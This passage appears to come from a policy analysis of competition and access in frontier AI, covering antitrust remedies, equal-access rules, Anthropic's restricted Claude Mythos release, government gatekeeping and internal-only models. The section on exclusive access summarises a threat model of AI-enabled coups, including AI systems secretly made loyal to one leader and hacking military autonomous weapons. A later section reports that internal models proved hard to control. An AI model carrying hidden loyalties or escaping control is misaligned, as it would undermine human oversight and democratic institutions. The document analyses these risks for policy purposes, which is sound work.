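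The dispute over payments matters because data cannot help a competitor that has no way to reach users. Mehta feared that banning the payments would hurt browser developers and phone makers that depend on them. A ban might even benefit Google at first, since many of these companies would probably keep Google as the default without being paid. He also rejected choice screens, which ask people to pick a search engine, because they had done little to reduce Google's share in Europe.

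Sharma doubts that the limits on Google's contracts will do much, since Google can still outbid everyone else. Soon after the judgment, Apple agreed to a multi-year deal to build Gemini into its Siri assistant. Bell's rivals had a similar problem reaching customers, because they could make telephones but not sell them to Bell's operating companies. Sharma is more hopeful about the shared data and live results, if the data are recent and competitors can combine them with their own technology. Most competitors still couldn't build a complete search engine, but they could offer specialised or more private services. A Google competitor helped fund the research behind his article, though he concludes that Google may well stay dominant despite the remedies.

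### WhatsApp and Android

The European Commission's order on WhatsApp directly concerns how AI assistants reach users. In October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to exclude general-purpose AI assistants from January 2026, while its own assistant, Meta AI, remained in the app. The Commission opened an investigation in December. Meta later offered to readmit rivals for a fee, but in June 2026 the Commission ordered it to restore free access.

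This is an interim order, which the Commission can make before finishing an investigation if it finds an apparent breach of competition law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. That risk was a reason to act quickly in the WhatsApp case, because people who get used to one assistant may not switch when its rivals return. Google cited the same kind of risk in the American case as a reason to wait.

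Meta argued that chatbots strained a system it had built for businesses to message their customers, and that people could easily find other assistants elsewhere, such as in app stores. Heavy traffic might justify limits or a fee, but Meta's offer of paid access suggests that its systems could handle the traffic. The argument about alternatives is stronger, because a developer with a popular app does not depend on WhatsApp. The order therefore probably matters most to smaller companies, which gain a way to reach WhatsApp's users but learn nothing about how Meta builds its models.

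On Android, the Commission relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that imposes duties on the largest digital platforms. These duties apply without the Commission having to prove that a platform has harmed competition. One of them is to give other companies free access to the phone features that the platform's own services use. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this duty meant for AI assistants that compete with Gemini, and it adopted measures in July.

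Access of this kind can matter as much as the quality of the model, because people are more likely to use an assistant that works with the rest of the phone than one they must open separately. But an assistant with such access might expose private messages or take actions the phone's owner did not intend, and Google has warned that further rules could compromise privacy and security. In response, the Commission relies on a safeguard in the Act that lets Google take steps to protect the integrity of its operating system if they are strictly necessary and proportionate and Google can justify them. Putting that burden on Google is sensible because outsiders would find it hard to tell a real security problem from an excuse to favour Gemini.

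The Act also contains a counterpart to the American data remedy. Google must give other search engines data on rankings, queries, clicks and views on fair terms, after anonymising any personal data. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings on this duty in parallel with those on Android, with both decisions due within six months. One issue was whether chatbot providers could also receive the data. Sharma argues that Google undermined such remedies in Europe by using its freedom to decide how to comply with the Act. He prefers the American arrangement, which gives the plaintiffs and the technical committee more control.

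### How long the orders took

The table measures each case from its formal start to the main order.

| Case | Formal start | Main order | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search, United States | October 2020 | December 2025 | About 5 years |
| WhatsApp, European Union | December 2025 | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AI assistants on Android, European Union | January 2026 | July 2026 | About 6 months |

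The Android figure excludes most of the time rivals waited. Google had been subject to the Digital Markets Act's duties since March 2024, so rivals waited more than two years for the Commission to specify what one of those duties required for AI assistants. Passing a law in advance avoids a trial over past conduct, but a broadly worded duty can still take years to produce results.

In the American search case, the parties were still arguing about how to share six years after the complaint. When the government sued, OpenAI's most advanced model was GPT-3, and ChatGPT came out two years later. All 13 OpenAI models in METR's analysis are more recent than the lawsuit. In the introduction's invented example, the leader goes in six years from having twice the capability of a follower that relies on its own research to having seven times as much.

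Mehta accounted for chatbots by covering any product that uses generative AI and has answering general questions among its main functions. He rejected Google's narrower definitions, which could have left out products other than Gemini and Google Assistant. An AI mandate would need similarly broad definitions to still apply after several generations of models. Even with broad definitions, data can lose its value before it is shared. Index data that would have been valuable in 2021 may be of little use to a chatbot developer that has built its own index by the time it qualifies.

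The WhatsApp order was much faster partly because the Commission only had to restore access that rivals had recently lost. Those rivals already had working products and knew how to connect them. The order was also reversible, because Meta could disconnect the rivals again if the Commission later cleared it. An order to share frontier weights would give rivals something new that no court could reliably take back, so a judge would have good reason to wait until the appeals were over.

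## Equal-access rules for frontier models sold as a service

A legislature could also require a leading AI developer to give competitors access to its models on the same terms as other customers, while letting it keep the weights on its own servers. No such rule is in force, but several writers proposed one in 2026. Their precedent is the law on common carriers, companies that must serve anyone who asks and may not discriminate unjustly. The US Congress wrote this duty into law for railways in 1887 and extended it to telegraph and telephone companies in 1910.

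### Providers that compete with their customers

Most companies that build AI applications pay a provider for hosted access to a model instead of training their own. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 40 per cent of the market for business customers at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. It takes these figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

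All three also sell applications. Brookings argues that their models have become so similar that selling access may not pay for their data centres, so they are moving into their customers' markets. For example, Anthropic supplies models to the popular programming tool Cursor and competes with it through its own tool, Claude Code.

In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) propose banning providers from unjustly discriminating between customers in price, speed or quality. Wheeler once chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies. Under their rule, a provider could not cut off a customer for competing with it in other areas, slow down competitors while giving its own applications priority, or use customers' data to copy their products. They want Congress or state legislatures to act.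 They note that the European Commission decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services.

Ramzanali and Wheeler's main example is Windsurf, a programming tool. In 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. Ramzanali and Wheeler also expected SpaceX, which owns xAI, to acquire Cursor, which would give Cursor and xAI a reason to favour each other. They compare these cases with internet providers that blocked or slowed competing voice and video services.

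Brookings describes two more cut-offs. In August 2025 Anthropic stopped serving OpenAI, saying OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before launch. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor to speed up its own development. All three cases involved a rival model developer or a company that such a rival might buy. They are weak evidence that providers shut out independent application builders, but good evidence that a leader will deny its models to companies trying to catch up. The proposed rule might not help those companies, because it protects customers that compete "in other areas".

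The telephone precedent has a similar gap. AT&T was already a common carrier, required to carry everyone's calls, when it refused to connect rivals' telephones. That requirement did not open the market for equipment.

### Why a provider might degrade its rivals' access

A provider can give competitors slower answers, lower usage limits or fewer features, which attracts less attention than cutting them off. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models when this would be profitable. It assumes that one provider sells inference (running a trained model to produce answers) to several application builders and also sells its own application. An application's quality depends partly on the inference it receives and partly on its builder's own work.

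The provider gives its own application better service than its rivals' if

α × m_U × s_U × [(1 − s_U) + s] > (p × ρ × η) / q

The symbols have these meanings:

- α is the share of an application's quality that comes from inference.
- m_U is the provider's profit margin on its own application.
- s_U is the market share of the provider's application, and s is the share of each rival.
- p is the price that rivals pay for access.
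- ρ is the probability that a rival enters the market using this provider.
- η measures how strongly entry responds to quality: if quality falls by 1 per cent, entry falls by η per cent.
- q is the quality of inference that rivals receive, from 0 to 1.

The left side is the provider's gain from making its own application better than its rivals', and the right side is the access revenue it loses when poor service drives rivals away.

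Suppose that α is 0.75, the margin is 0.5, the provider's application has 40 per cent of the market and each of eight rivals has 5 per cent. The left side is then 0.098. If p is 0.15, ρ and η are both 0.5, and q is 0.8, the right side is 0.047, so discrimination is profitable. If rivals can easily move to another provider and η is 1.5, the right side rises to 0.141 and discrimination is no longer profitable.

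A low access price makes discrimination more attractive, because the provider loses less when a rival leaves. A regulator that capped the price without checking quality could therefore make the service worse. Besanson shows that a provider may treat application builders well while they are choosing a model, then degrade their service once switching becomes expensive.

Access tiers can have the same effect without any difference in speed. A provider may sell one model to everyone and reserve a stronger one for selected partners. Besanson defines τ as the capability gap between the two models, as a fraction of the stronger model's capability, and κ as the share of paying customers without access to the stronger model. If the general model scores 70 on a test and the restricted one scores 100, τ is 0.3. The provider's gain from shutting out rivals rises with τ as long as some customers lack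 access, and with κ as long as there is a gap. Competition among generally available models does not remove this advantage. A provider may also restrict a model for security reasons, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, and Besanson accepts that this can benefit society.

The paper's figures for individual companies are only illustrative. The paper puts the quality gap at 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business, but nobody has measured these gaps, and Besanson chose several inputs by judgement. The Google figure also conflicts with the paper's formula, in which the gap equals the left side of the condition minus the right, divided by a cost parameter that Besanson sets to 1. With his inputs for Google, including 20 rivals, the left side cannot exceed 0.084 whatever the market shares. The estimate that discrimination costs society $35 billion to $95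 billion a year is equally speculative. The model is useful for explaining incentives, but a regulator should not use its numbers to decide which companies to regulate.

### The Neutral Inference rule

Besanson's proposed remedy, Neutral Inference, has four parts.

| Part | What the provider must do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | Give comparable outside customers materially the same speed, reliability and usage limits as its own applications | Block abuse and honour contracts for larger volumes |
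| Transparent routing | Record which tools its assistant could have used, which it chose and any commercial ties | Choose its own tool unless outside ones are objectively better |
| Fair terms | Offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and not punish customers for also using another provider | Set its own prices |
| Rules for restricted models | Publish its reasons, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need and state the conditions for wider release | Restrict a model for genuine safety reasons |

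The rule would apply only if customers depended heavily on the provider, the provider competed with them, switching was expensive, and there was evidence of discrimination or unexplained access tiers. These conditions would spare smaller developers, but they would delay protection until some harm had probably occurred.

To detect discrimination, auditors would spend months repeatedly sending identical requests through the provider's own application and through the service it sells to developers. The results could still be hard to interpret, because the application may add instructions, search results or stored answers, which can be legitimate product features. In early 2026, developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected Anthropic of moving compute to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson concludes that public data cannot distinguish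 deliberate degradation from a shortage of capacity or a change in how people used the model. A provider might also replace a model before auditors finished testing it.

Besanson would also allow small differences in quality, because some of the provider's investment depends on profits from its own applications. He mentions a tolerance of 10 to 15 per cent but does not derive it from the model.

### Why courts seldom order access

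Without a new law, an excluded competitor could rely on the essential-facilities doctrine, under which a company that controls something its competitors cannot do without may have to share it. In 1912 the US Supreme Court ordered a group of railways that controlled the crossings at St Louis to admit other railways on equal terms. In 1983 a federal appeals court applied the doctrine to AT&T, which had refused to connect a long-distance competitor, MCI, to its local networks. MCI had to show that a monopolist controlled the facility and had denied access to it, that a competitor could not reasonably duplicate it, and that sharing was feasible.

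The Supreme Court has since made such cases very hard to win. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it said it had never recognised the doctrine and saw no need to accept or reject it. The Court warned that forced sharing can discourage both the owner and its competitors from investing, and that judges are poorly suited to setting prices and other terms. It distinguished *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a ski company had ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller competitor. An AI provider that gave up a profitable customer to weaken a competitor might fall under *Aspen Skiing*. But the customer would first have to prove that the provider had monopoly power, which is difficult when three companies sell similar models.

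The main EU precedent is *Bronner* (1998), in which a newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. A court can order access if the facility is indispensable, refusal would probably eliminate competition, and the owner has no objective justification for refusing. If intellectual property protects the facility, the refusal must also prevent the competitor from offering a new product.

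Recent cases have limited where these conditions apply. The law firm Linklaters explains that the Court of Justice did not require them in *Google Shopping*, because Google already gave competitors access and was accused of discriminating against those competitors. In a case about Android Auto, Google's software for car screens, an adviser to the Court argued that the conditions cover only infrastructure a company built and reserved for itself. Linklaters objected that platforms can be partly open, and that the adviser's approach would draw competition law into negotiations over development costs, but the Court largely agreed with the adviser in February 2025.

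An AI model that a dominant provider already sells to thousands of companies looks like an open platform, so the provider might have to justify excluding a competitor even if the model was not indispensable. *Bronner* would still fully protect a model that the provider kept for its own research. American law makes a similar distinction, since part of the reasoning in *Trinko* was that Verizon did not otherwise sell the services its competitors wanted. Both systems are therefore least likely to make developers share the models that could do most to widen a lead, which gives developers some reason never to start selling them.

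Zapata Sevilla, in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, argues that courts should keep the standard for ordering access to general-purpose models strict. If a developer must share its successes, it has less reason to risk money on projects that may fail, as Windows Phone and Google Plus did. He also opposes a law requiring access in advance, noting that European telecommunications regulation is still expanding after more than twenty years of opening the sector to competition. He concedes that requiring proof of indispensability may be too strict for digital markets, and suggests that courts ask why the provider refused access. Giving up short-term profits to harm competitors, for example, would count against the provider.

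His argument works best while competitors can still build their own models. He cites the legal scholar Inge Graef, who instead favours easier access when a company's position is entrenched, because competition to replace it is already weak. If AI-automated research quickly widened a lead, a court applying the strict standard might find the leader's model indispensable only after competitors had fallen too far behind to benefit from access.

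### Whether competing suppliers are enough

Critics doubt there is a problem to solve. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, points out that no major component of AI, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications, comes from only one company. He lists more than a dozen model developers and recalls that Nokia and BlackBerry once seemed unbeatable in mobile phones. He thinks regulators are trying to punish harm to competition before any has occurred.

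Brookings also accepts that exclusion may not currently work. The best programming models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google improved at about the same time, and application builders can also use Chinese open-weight models. In Besanson's model, these alternatives mean a high η, which makes discrimination expensive for the provider. Many application builders already use software that lets them switch models easily.

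But Barnett's list doesn't show how many of the suppliers have a frontier model. If one developer pulled far ahead, the others would no longer offer an equal substitute. Competition today is therefore a good reason not to require equal access yet, but a weaker objection to a law that would take effect only if the lead passed a set size.

The critics' case against price regulation is stronger. Besanson rejects setting the access price at cost plus a fixed margin because it would reduce innovation. Cheap access to the leading developer's model could also take customers from smaller developers, as Brave feared in the Google search case.

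However, a rule that only bans discrimination leaves a loophole. Suppose a provider charges everyone $10 for inference that costs it $4. Its own application division also "pays" $10, but that money stays inside the company. The provider can sell its application for $9 and still earn $5, while a competitor that matches that price loses money. EU law can treat this tactic, known as a margin squeeze, as an abuse of dominance. To prevent it, a regulator would have to compare the access price with the price of the provider's own application, even if the regulator set neither.

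### Contract terms against training competitors

Even equal access might do little for rival model developers, because providers restrict what customers can do with their models. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves. Customers own the answers they receive, but Anthropic can suspend a customer that breaks this rule. It can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice.

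Anthropic's wording could cover an application that competes with Claude Code as well as a rival model. The terms of its two main competitors are narrower. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement bans using its models' output to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions. OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* allowed customers to train models to sort data, if they kept those models private, and to adapt OpenAI's own models. Google's April 2025 *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bar customers from using the service to develop competing models. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI in November 2025 and found that their strictness varied substantially.

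A court might not enforce these bans. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* argues that copyright probably does not protect a model's answers, which weakens a provider's claim to control their use. When the article came out in 2025, some developers had suspended accounts under such terms, but none had sought damages or a court order to enforce them. A provider can stop serving a customer without going to court, however. If an equal-access rule let providers enforce their existing terms, a provider could still cut off a competitor and say that it was punishing a breach of contract.

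Providers also cooperate to detect breaches. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information about attempts to distil their models.

### What a rule would have to add

To help rivals catch up, an equal-access rule would first have to let them use the leader's models in their own research. A developer can use a rival's model to write code, run experiments and check results without training its own models on the answers. xAI's use of Claude suggests that this is valuable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged that the company is "not perfectly good" at preventing other developers from using its models internally. A right to such use would give rivals some of the leader's research speed.

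A right to train on a model's answers would go further, because rivals could distil much of the model's capability into their own models. Application builders would not need this right. It would also remove the main safety advantage of hosted access, because the provider could not control a rival's copy or prevent its publication. A legislature could limit the right to approved developers with strong security and charge them a fee, much as FIFRA makes competitors pay for pesticide data, but providers would still need to look for unapproved distillation.

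Neither right would apply to a model that the leader had not released. If capability doubled every three months and the leader used each model internally for six months before selling it, even customers with equal access would get a model only a quarter as capable as the leader's best. Besanson's fourth part would not close this gap, because it requires a provider to explain its access tiers only when some customers get a stronger model than others, so it would not cover a model that no customer gets.

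A legislature could instead require the leading developer to offer rivals each model once the developer's own researchers began to use it routinely. This would intrude far more than the railway and telephone rules, which covered services that companies already sold. Outsiders might get access to a model before the developer had finished testing it for dangerous capabilities. The developer could also avoid the duty by calling its internal use an experiment, so a regulator would need access to the developer's records.

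Rivals would need enough capacity as well. Under a rule that guaranteed equal speed for each request, they could still be limited to far fewer requests than the leader. If the leader ran a million copies of a model on its own research and had enough chips to run only a thousand more for rivals, they could have identical terms and still fall behind. Reserving some of the leader's chips for rivals would help, but it would also slow the leader's own research and give it less reason to buy more chips.

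## The restricted release of Claude Mythos

An equal-access rule would cover the models a developer sells, but not a model it considers too dangerous to sell. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave it only to selected organisations. No law or court required the company to share or withhold it. Anthropic used staged access, which means giving a model to selected users first and to more users later. This limits proliferation, but until more users get access, one company controls a powerful technology that almost nobody else can use.

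### Why Anthropic withheld it

Mythos is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic restricted its release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system with a reputation for security. The same skill can help defenders repair flaws or attackers break in, and Anthropic expected other models to acquire it soon.

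The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested some of these claims independently. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds of test. In the first, a set of short exercises, a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

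The simulation was easier than a real attack. The institute told Mythos to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody defended the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, which focused on industrial equipment.

A newer version of Mythos overcame that failure in mid-May, completing the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A stronger version of a model may appear under the same name, so a decision about who may use it can go out of date within weeks.

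### Who received it and on what terms

Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, had 11 outside launch partners. Three were the large cloud providers, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, and two were the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The others were Apple, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos and could use it to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software.

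The participants all had access through Anthropic or a large cloud provider, so Anthropic did not have to give them the weights. It offered up to $100 million in free use, a little under $2 million each if shared equally. After that, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

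Anthropic shared the model voluntarily, so no lawsuit or rulemaking delayed access. Many partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks when the company announced it. But Glasswing did little to increase contestability. Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, was a launch partner, but it received the model for defensive security work, not to develop a rival model. OpenAI was not among the launch partners.

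Access widened six months later, on 6 October, when Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access. Anthropic had planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, and to let security professionals apply through the program for exemptions if the safeguards blocked legitimate work. Those who qualify can use Claude Mythos 5.1 and other recent models with fewer of the automatic filters that block risky requests. Glasswing's members moved to a level called Specialized Access. Security professionals no longer needed an invitation, though Anthropic still ran the program.

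### Why exclusive access could be dangerous

A year before Glasswing, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warned of the opposite danger. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. The paper argues that if AI could replace these people, a small group could seize power without their help, even in an established democracy.

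This could happen if the AI systems in an army or government obeyed a single leader. It could also happen if a developer's chief executive secretly made its AI loyal to him, and each generation passed that loyalty on to the next. Mythos is most relevant to another danger in the report, that a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking.

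Forethought's argument for this danger starts from the fact that only a few organisations can afford to develop frontier models. Once AI does most AI research, the leading developer could pull far ahead of the others. Its executives, or government officials, could then demand exclusive use of the newest systems, citing security or productivity. By 2030, an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. The people in control could have these copies develop new weapons, hack into and take over a military's autonomous weapons, or find legal ways to weaken a constitution.

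They would not need to defeat an entire army. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Exclusive access also makes secret loyalties harder to detect, because the people checking an AI system would have weaker tools than those who had tampered with it.

Forethought therefore recommends that developers share their AI capabilities with several independent parties, who could then defend themselves against the leader's AI and check its systems for tampering. The report also recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and avoid concentrating AI development in one national project unless this is needed to reduce other risks. It concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power, but argues that no single person could remove others, such as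 technically enforced limits on use.

A developer could share access in this way without releasing the weights openly, by hosting the model for a parliament, a court's technical advisers, rival developers and allied governments. But the control that lets a developer cut off a criminal would also let it cut off a parliament during a political crisis, when access would matter most. Giving several trusted parties their own copies of the weights would prevent this, but each copy would be another target for thieves. Forethought's summary of its recommendations does not settle how much control recipients should have, although that choice greatly affects how much sharing power conflicts with containing danger.

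### Two readings of Glasswing

Glasswing can look like responsible staging or like the exclusive access that Forethought warned about. The same features of the programme support both views.

| Feature | How it limits misuse | What it does to the balance of power |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Anthropic can cut off a user who attacks someone | Anthropic can cut off any user, for any reason |
| Selected organisations | Fewer people can misuse the model | Anthropic chooses whose software gets attention first |
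| Defensive purpose | Partners should not use the model for attacks | Partners get little help in competing with Anthropic |
| Repairs to widely used software | Attackers lose the use of a flaw | Anthropic's own staff lose the use of it too |

The case for a staged release is that defenders need more time than attackers. An attacker can succeed with a single flaw, whereas defenders have to find it, repair it and get millions of people to install the repair. A general release would have given both groups the model on the same day, but Glasswing gave the organisations that maintain widely used software a head start. Everyone who installs a repair benefits from it, including people who will never use Mythos. Repairs also make the hacking in Forethought's scenario a little harder for anyone to carry out, including people inside Anthropic.

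The release can also be read less favourably, because Anthropic alone decided which software was critical and which organisations it could trust. Ten of the 11 outside launch partners were large American companies, and none of the 11 was an independent watchdog. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so they had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company. For a time, Anthropic also knew about many flaws that nobody had repaired. It published only a coded fingerprint of each, which would let it prove later what it had found without helping attackers. This is good security practice, but any intelligence agency would have valued the list of unrepaired flaws.

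The argument for staging is stronger for the Mythos of April 2026. Forethought's scenario requires AI that surpasses the best human experts in several fields, whereas the AI Security Institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network. More than 50 organisations outside Anthropic could use it. The immediate danger was that criminals would get it before anyone had repaired the flaws. Concentrated control would become the greater concern with a much more capable model, and nothing in Glasswing would have forced Anthropic to widen access. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large security projects like this.

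### The government as a second gatekeeper

The US government soon took a larger part in deciding who got new models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directed federal agencies to protect government systems from AI-enabled attacks and work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

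Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* explains that agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model. A developer could choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing the model with trusted partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) adds that the National Security Agency would run classified tests of AI capabilities.

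The order was not meant to create a licensing system. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the order explicitly prohibits any requirement for a licence or advance approval to develop or distribute a model. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump had refused to sign a stronger draft on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

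Some observers doubted that the system would stay voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested that it could become the basis for more substantial oversight. TechTarget questioned whether companies that wanted government contracts would feel free to refuse.

In July, CNBC reported that the administration was already deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the government had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The government's own programme was called Gold Eagle. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed. With so few sources, it is hard to know how often officials had overruled a developer.

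*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare on 13 October, described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system and noted that the administration had still not published the framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could see it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An organisation that was denied access might therefore never learn what standard it had to meet. A ban on sharing with foreign governments could also prevent tests like those of the AI Security Institute, which publishes its results and does not answer to the White House.

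Government approval has advantages. Officials may know about threats that a developer does not, and they can stop it from favouring its commercial allies. Unlike Anthropic's managers, they also answer to voters, at least indirectly. But requiring approval does not widen access to a model, and may narrow it, because the government can refuse organisations that the developer would have accepted.

The 30-day review could even concentrate access temporarily, because the developer and the executive branch might be the only ones with the new model during that month. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the people most likely to use AI to stage a coup. On the evidence so far, the government has added a second gatekeeper without giving independent parties any control.

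Control would be more widely shared if the government published its criteria, gave reasons for refusals and let an independent body review them. Forethought also recommends technical expertise in both the legislature and the executive, so that Congress could examine decisions itself. The government could keep classified details secret without hiding the whole framework. Congress could build these proposals on the structure that Executive Order 14409 already gives agencies.

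### Models that stay inside the company

A gatekeeper that controls releases has no power over a model its developer never releases. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, found that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

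Mills's sources were anonymous, and their fears do not show how far ahead the internal models were. But the public had already seen some of what unreleased models could do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that unreleased Claude models also found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. Anthropic's disclosure let them start work on the problem without access to the model, so a duty to report dangerous findings could help defenders even when a developer shares nothing else.

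Some people see internal use as a solution. As Mills describes it, the most capable AI could stay inside a few leading companies, which would sell products built on it for business, science and mathematics. This would keep the model's weights and full capabilities away from criminals. But it would also be the most complete form of exclusive access, and rivals could not study the model or use it in their own research.

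Keeping a model internal does not make it harmless either, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Mills also reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* adds that a company could build AI safely and still gain illegitimate power, just by tightly controlling an AI workforce that could do more than millions of top human experts.

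Like the duty to publish small analogs, a sharing duty that starts on release does not cover these models, and a strict safety test for release can push developers to withhold more of them. A law aimed at a self-reinforcing lead would have to apply from the end of training or the start of internal use.

Regulators would also have to know that an internal model exists. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that a voluntary White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Leading developers signed it in September. Embedded evaluators can discover that a company is using a dangerous model internally and warn others, but they have no comparable AI of their own, so they cannot do much to counter a company that ignores them. It would also help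 if developers disclosed how they use their compute, as Forethought recommends, because this could reveal a sudden shift towards internal research.

### A pause before a model helps build the next

On 30 November 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more direct limit on internal use. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Amodei aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which no people are involved.

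The proposal is not law, but Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day version as an experiment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The experiment covers each new Anthropic model that advances the frontier.

Amodei presented the pause as a safety measure, but it could also limit a lead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer needs 12 months to build its next model and each new model doubles the speed of its research, so successive models take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on. With a three-month waiting period, the developer starts each project with older models and switches to a newer one when its wait ends. A rival follows the same path six months later but does not have to wait, because its models only match what the leader has already built. The table gives the month in which each developer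 finishes each model.

| Model | Leader without a wait | Leader with a wait | Rival without a wait | Lead if only the leader waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 6.0 months |
| Second | 18.0 | 19.5 | 24.0 | 4.5 months |
| Third | 21.0 | 24.0 | 27.0 | 3.0 months |
| Fourth | 22.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 | 1.5 months |
| Fifth | 23.25 | 28.5 | 29.25 | 0.75 months |

The three-month wait slows the leader only slightly at first, because building a model takes much longer. As research accelerates, the wait takes up a larger share of each project. The rival would finish the sixth model slightly before the leader and would then have to wait itself. The lead could therefore pass back and forth without either company giving the other anything.

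The result is much weaker if every developer has to wait. The rival then stays six months behind, but both companies progress more slowly, so six months is a smaller lead. When the leader finishes its fifth model, the rival is three models behind instead of four. The extra time could also help the rival in ways the example leaves out, since employees would have longer to change jobs and competitors longer to work out the leader's methods.

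Which result is closer to the truth would depend on the law's wording. Anthropic's 14-day commitment covers only models that advance the frontier, so a similar law would exempt a follower that was still catching up. Amodei's longer proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a legislature would have to specify the baseline. If it compared each model with the same developer's previous one, followers would have to wait too.

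A pause should also hurt investment less than a duty to share weights, because the developer could still sell its new model during the pause and would not have to share its methods. It would lose some research speed, which matters most to a company that expected its lead to keep growing. Because the developer shares no weights, the pause creates no new way for criminals to get them.

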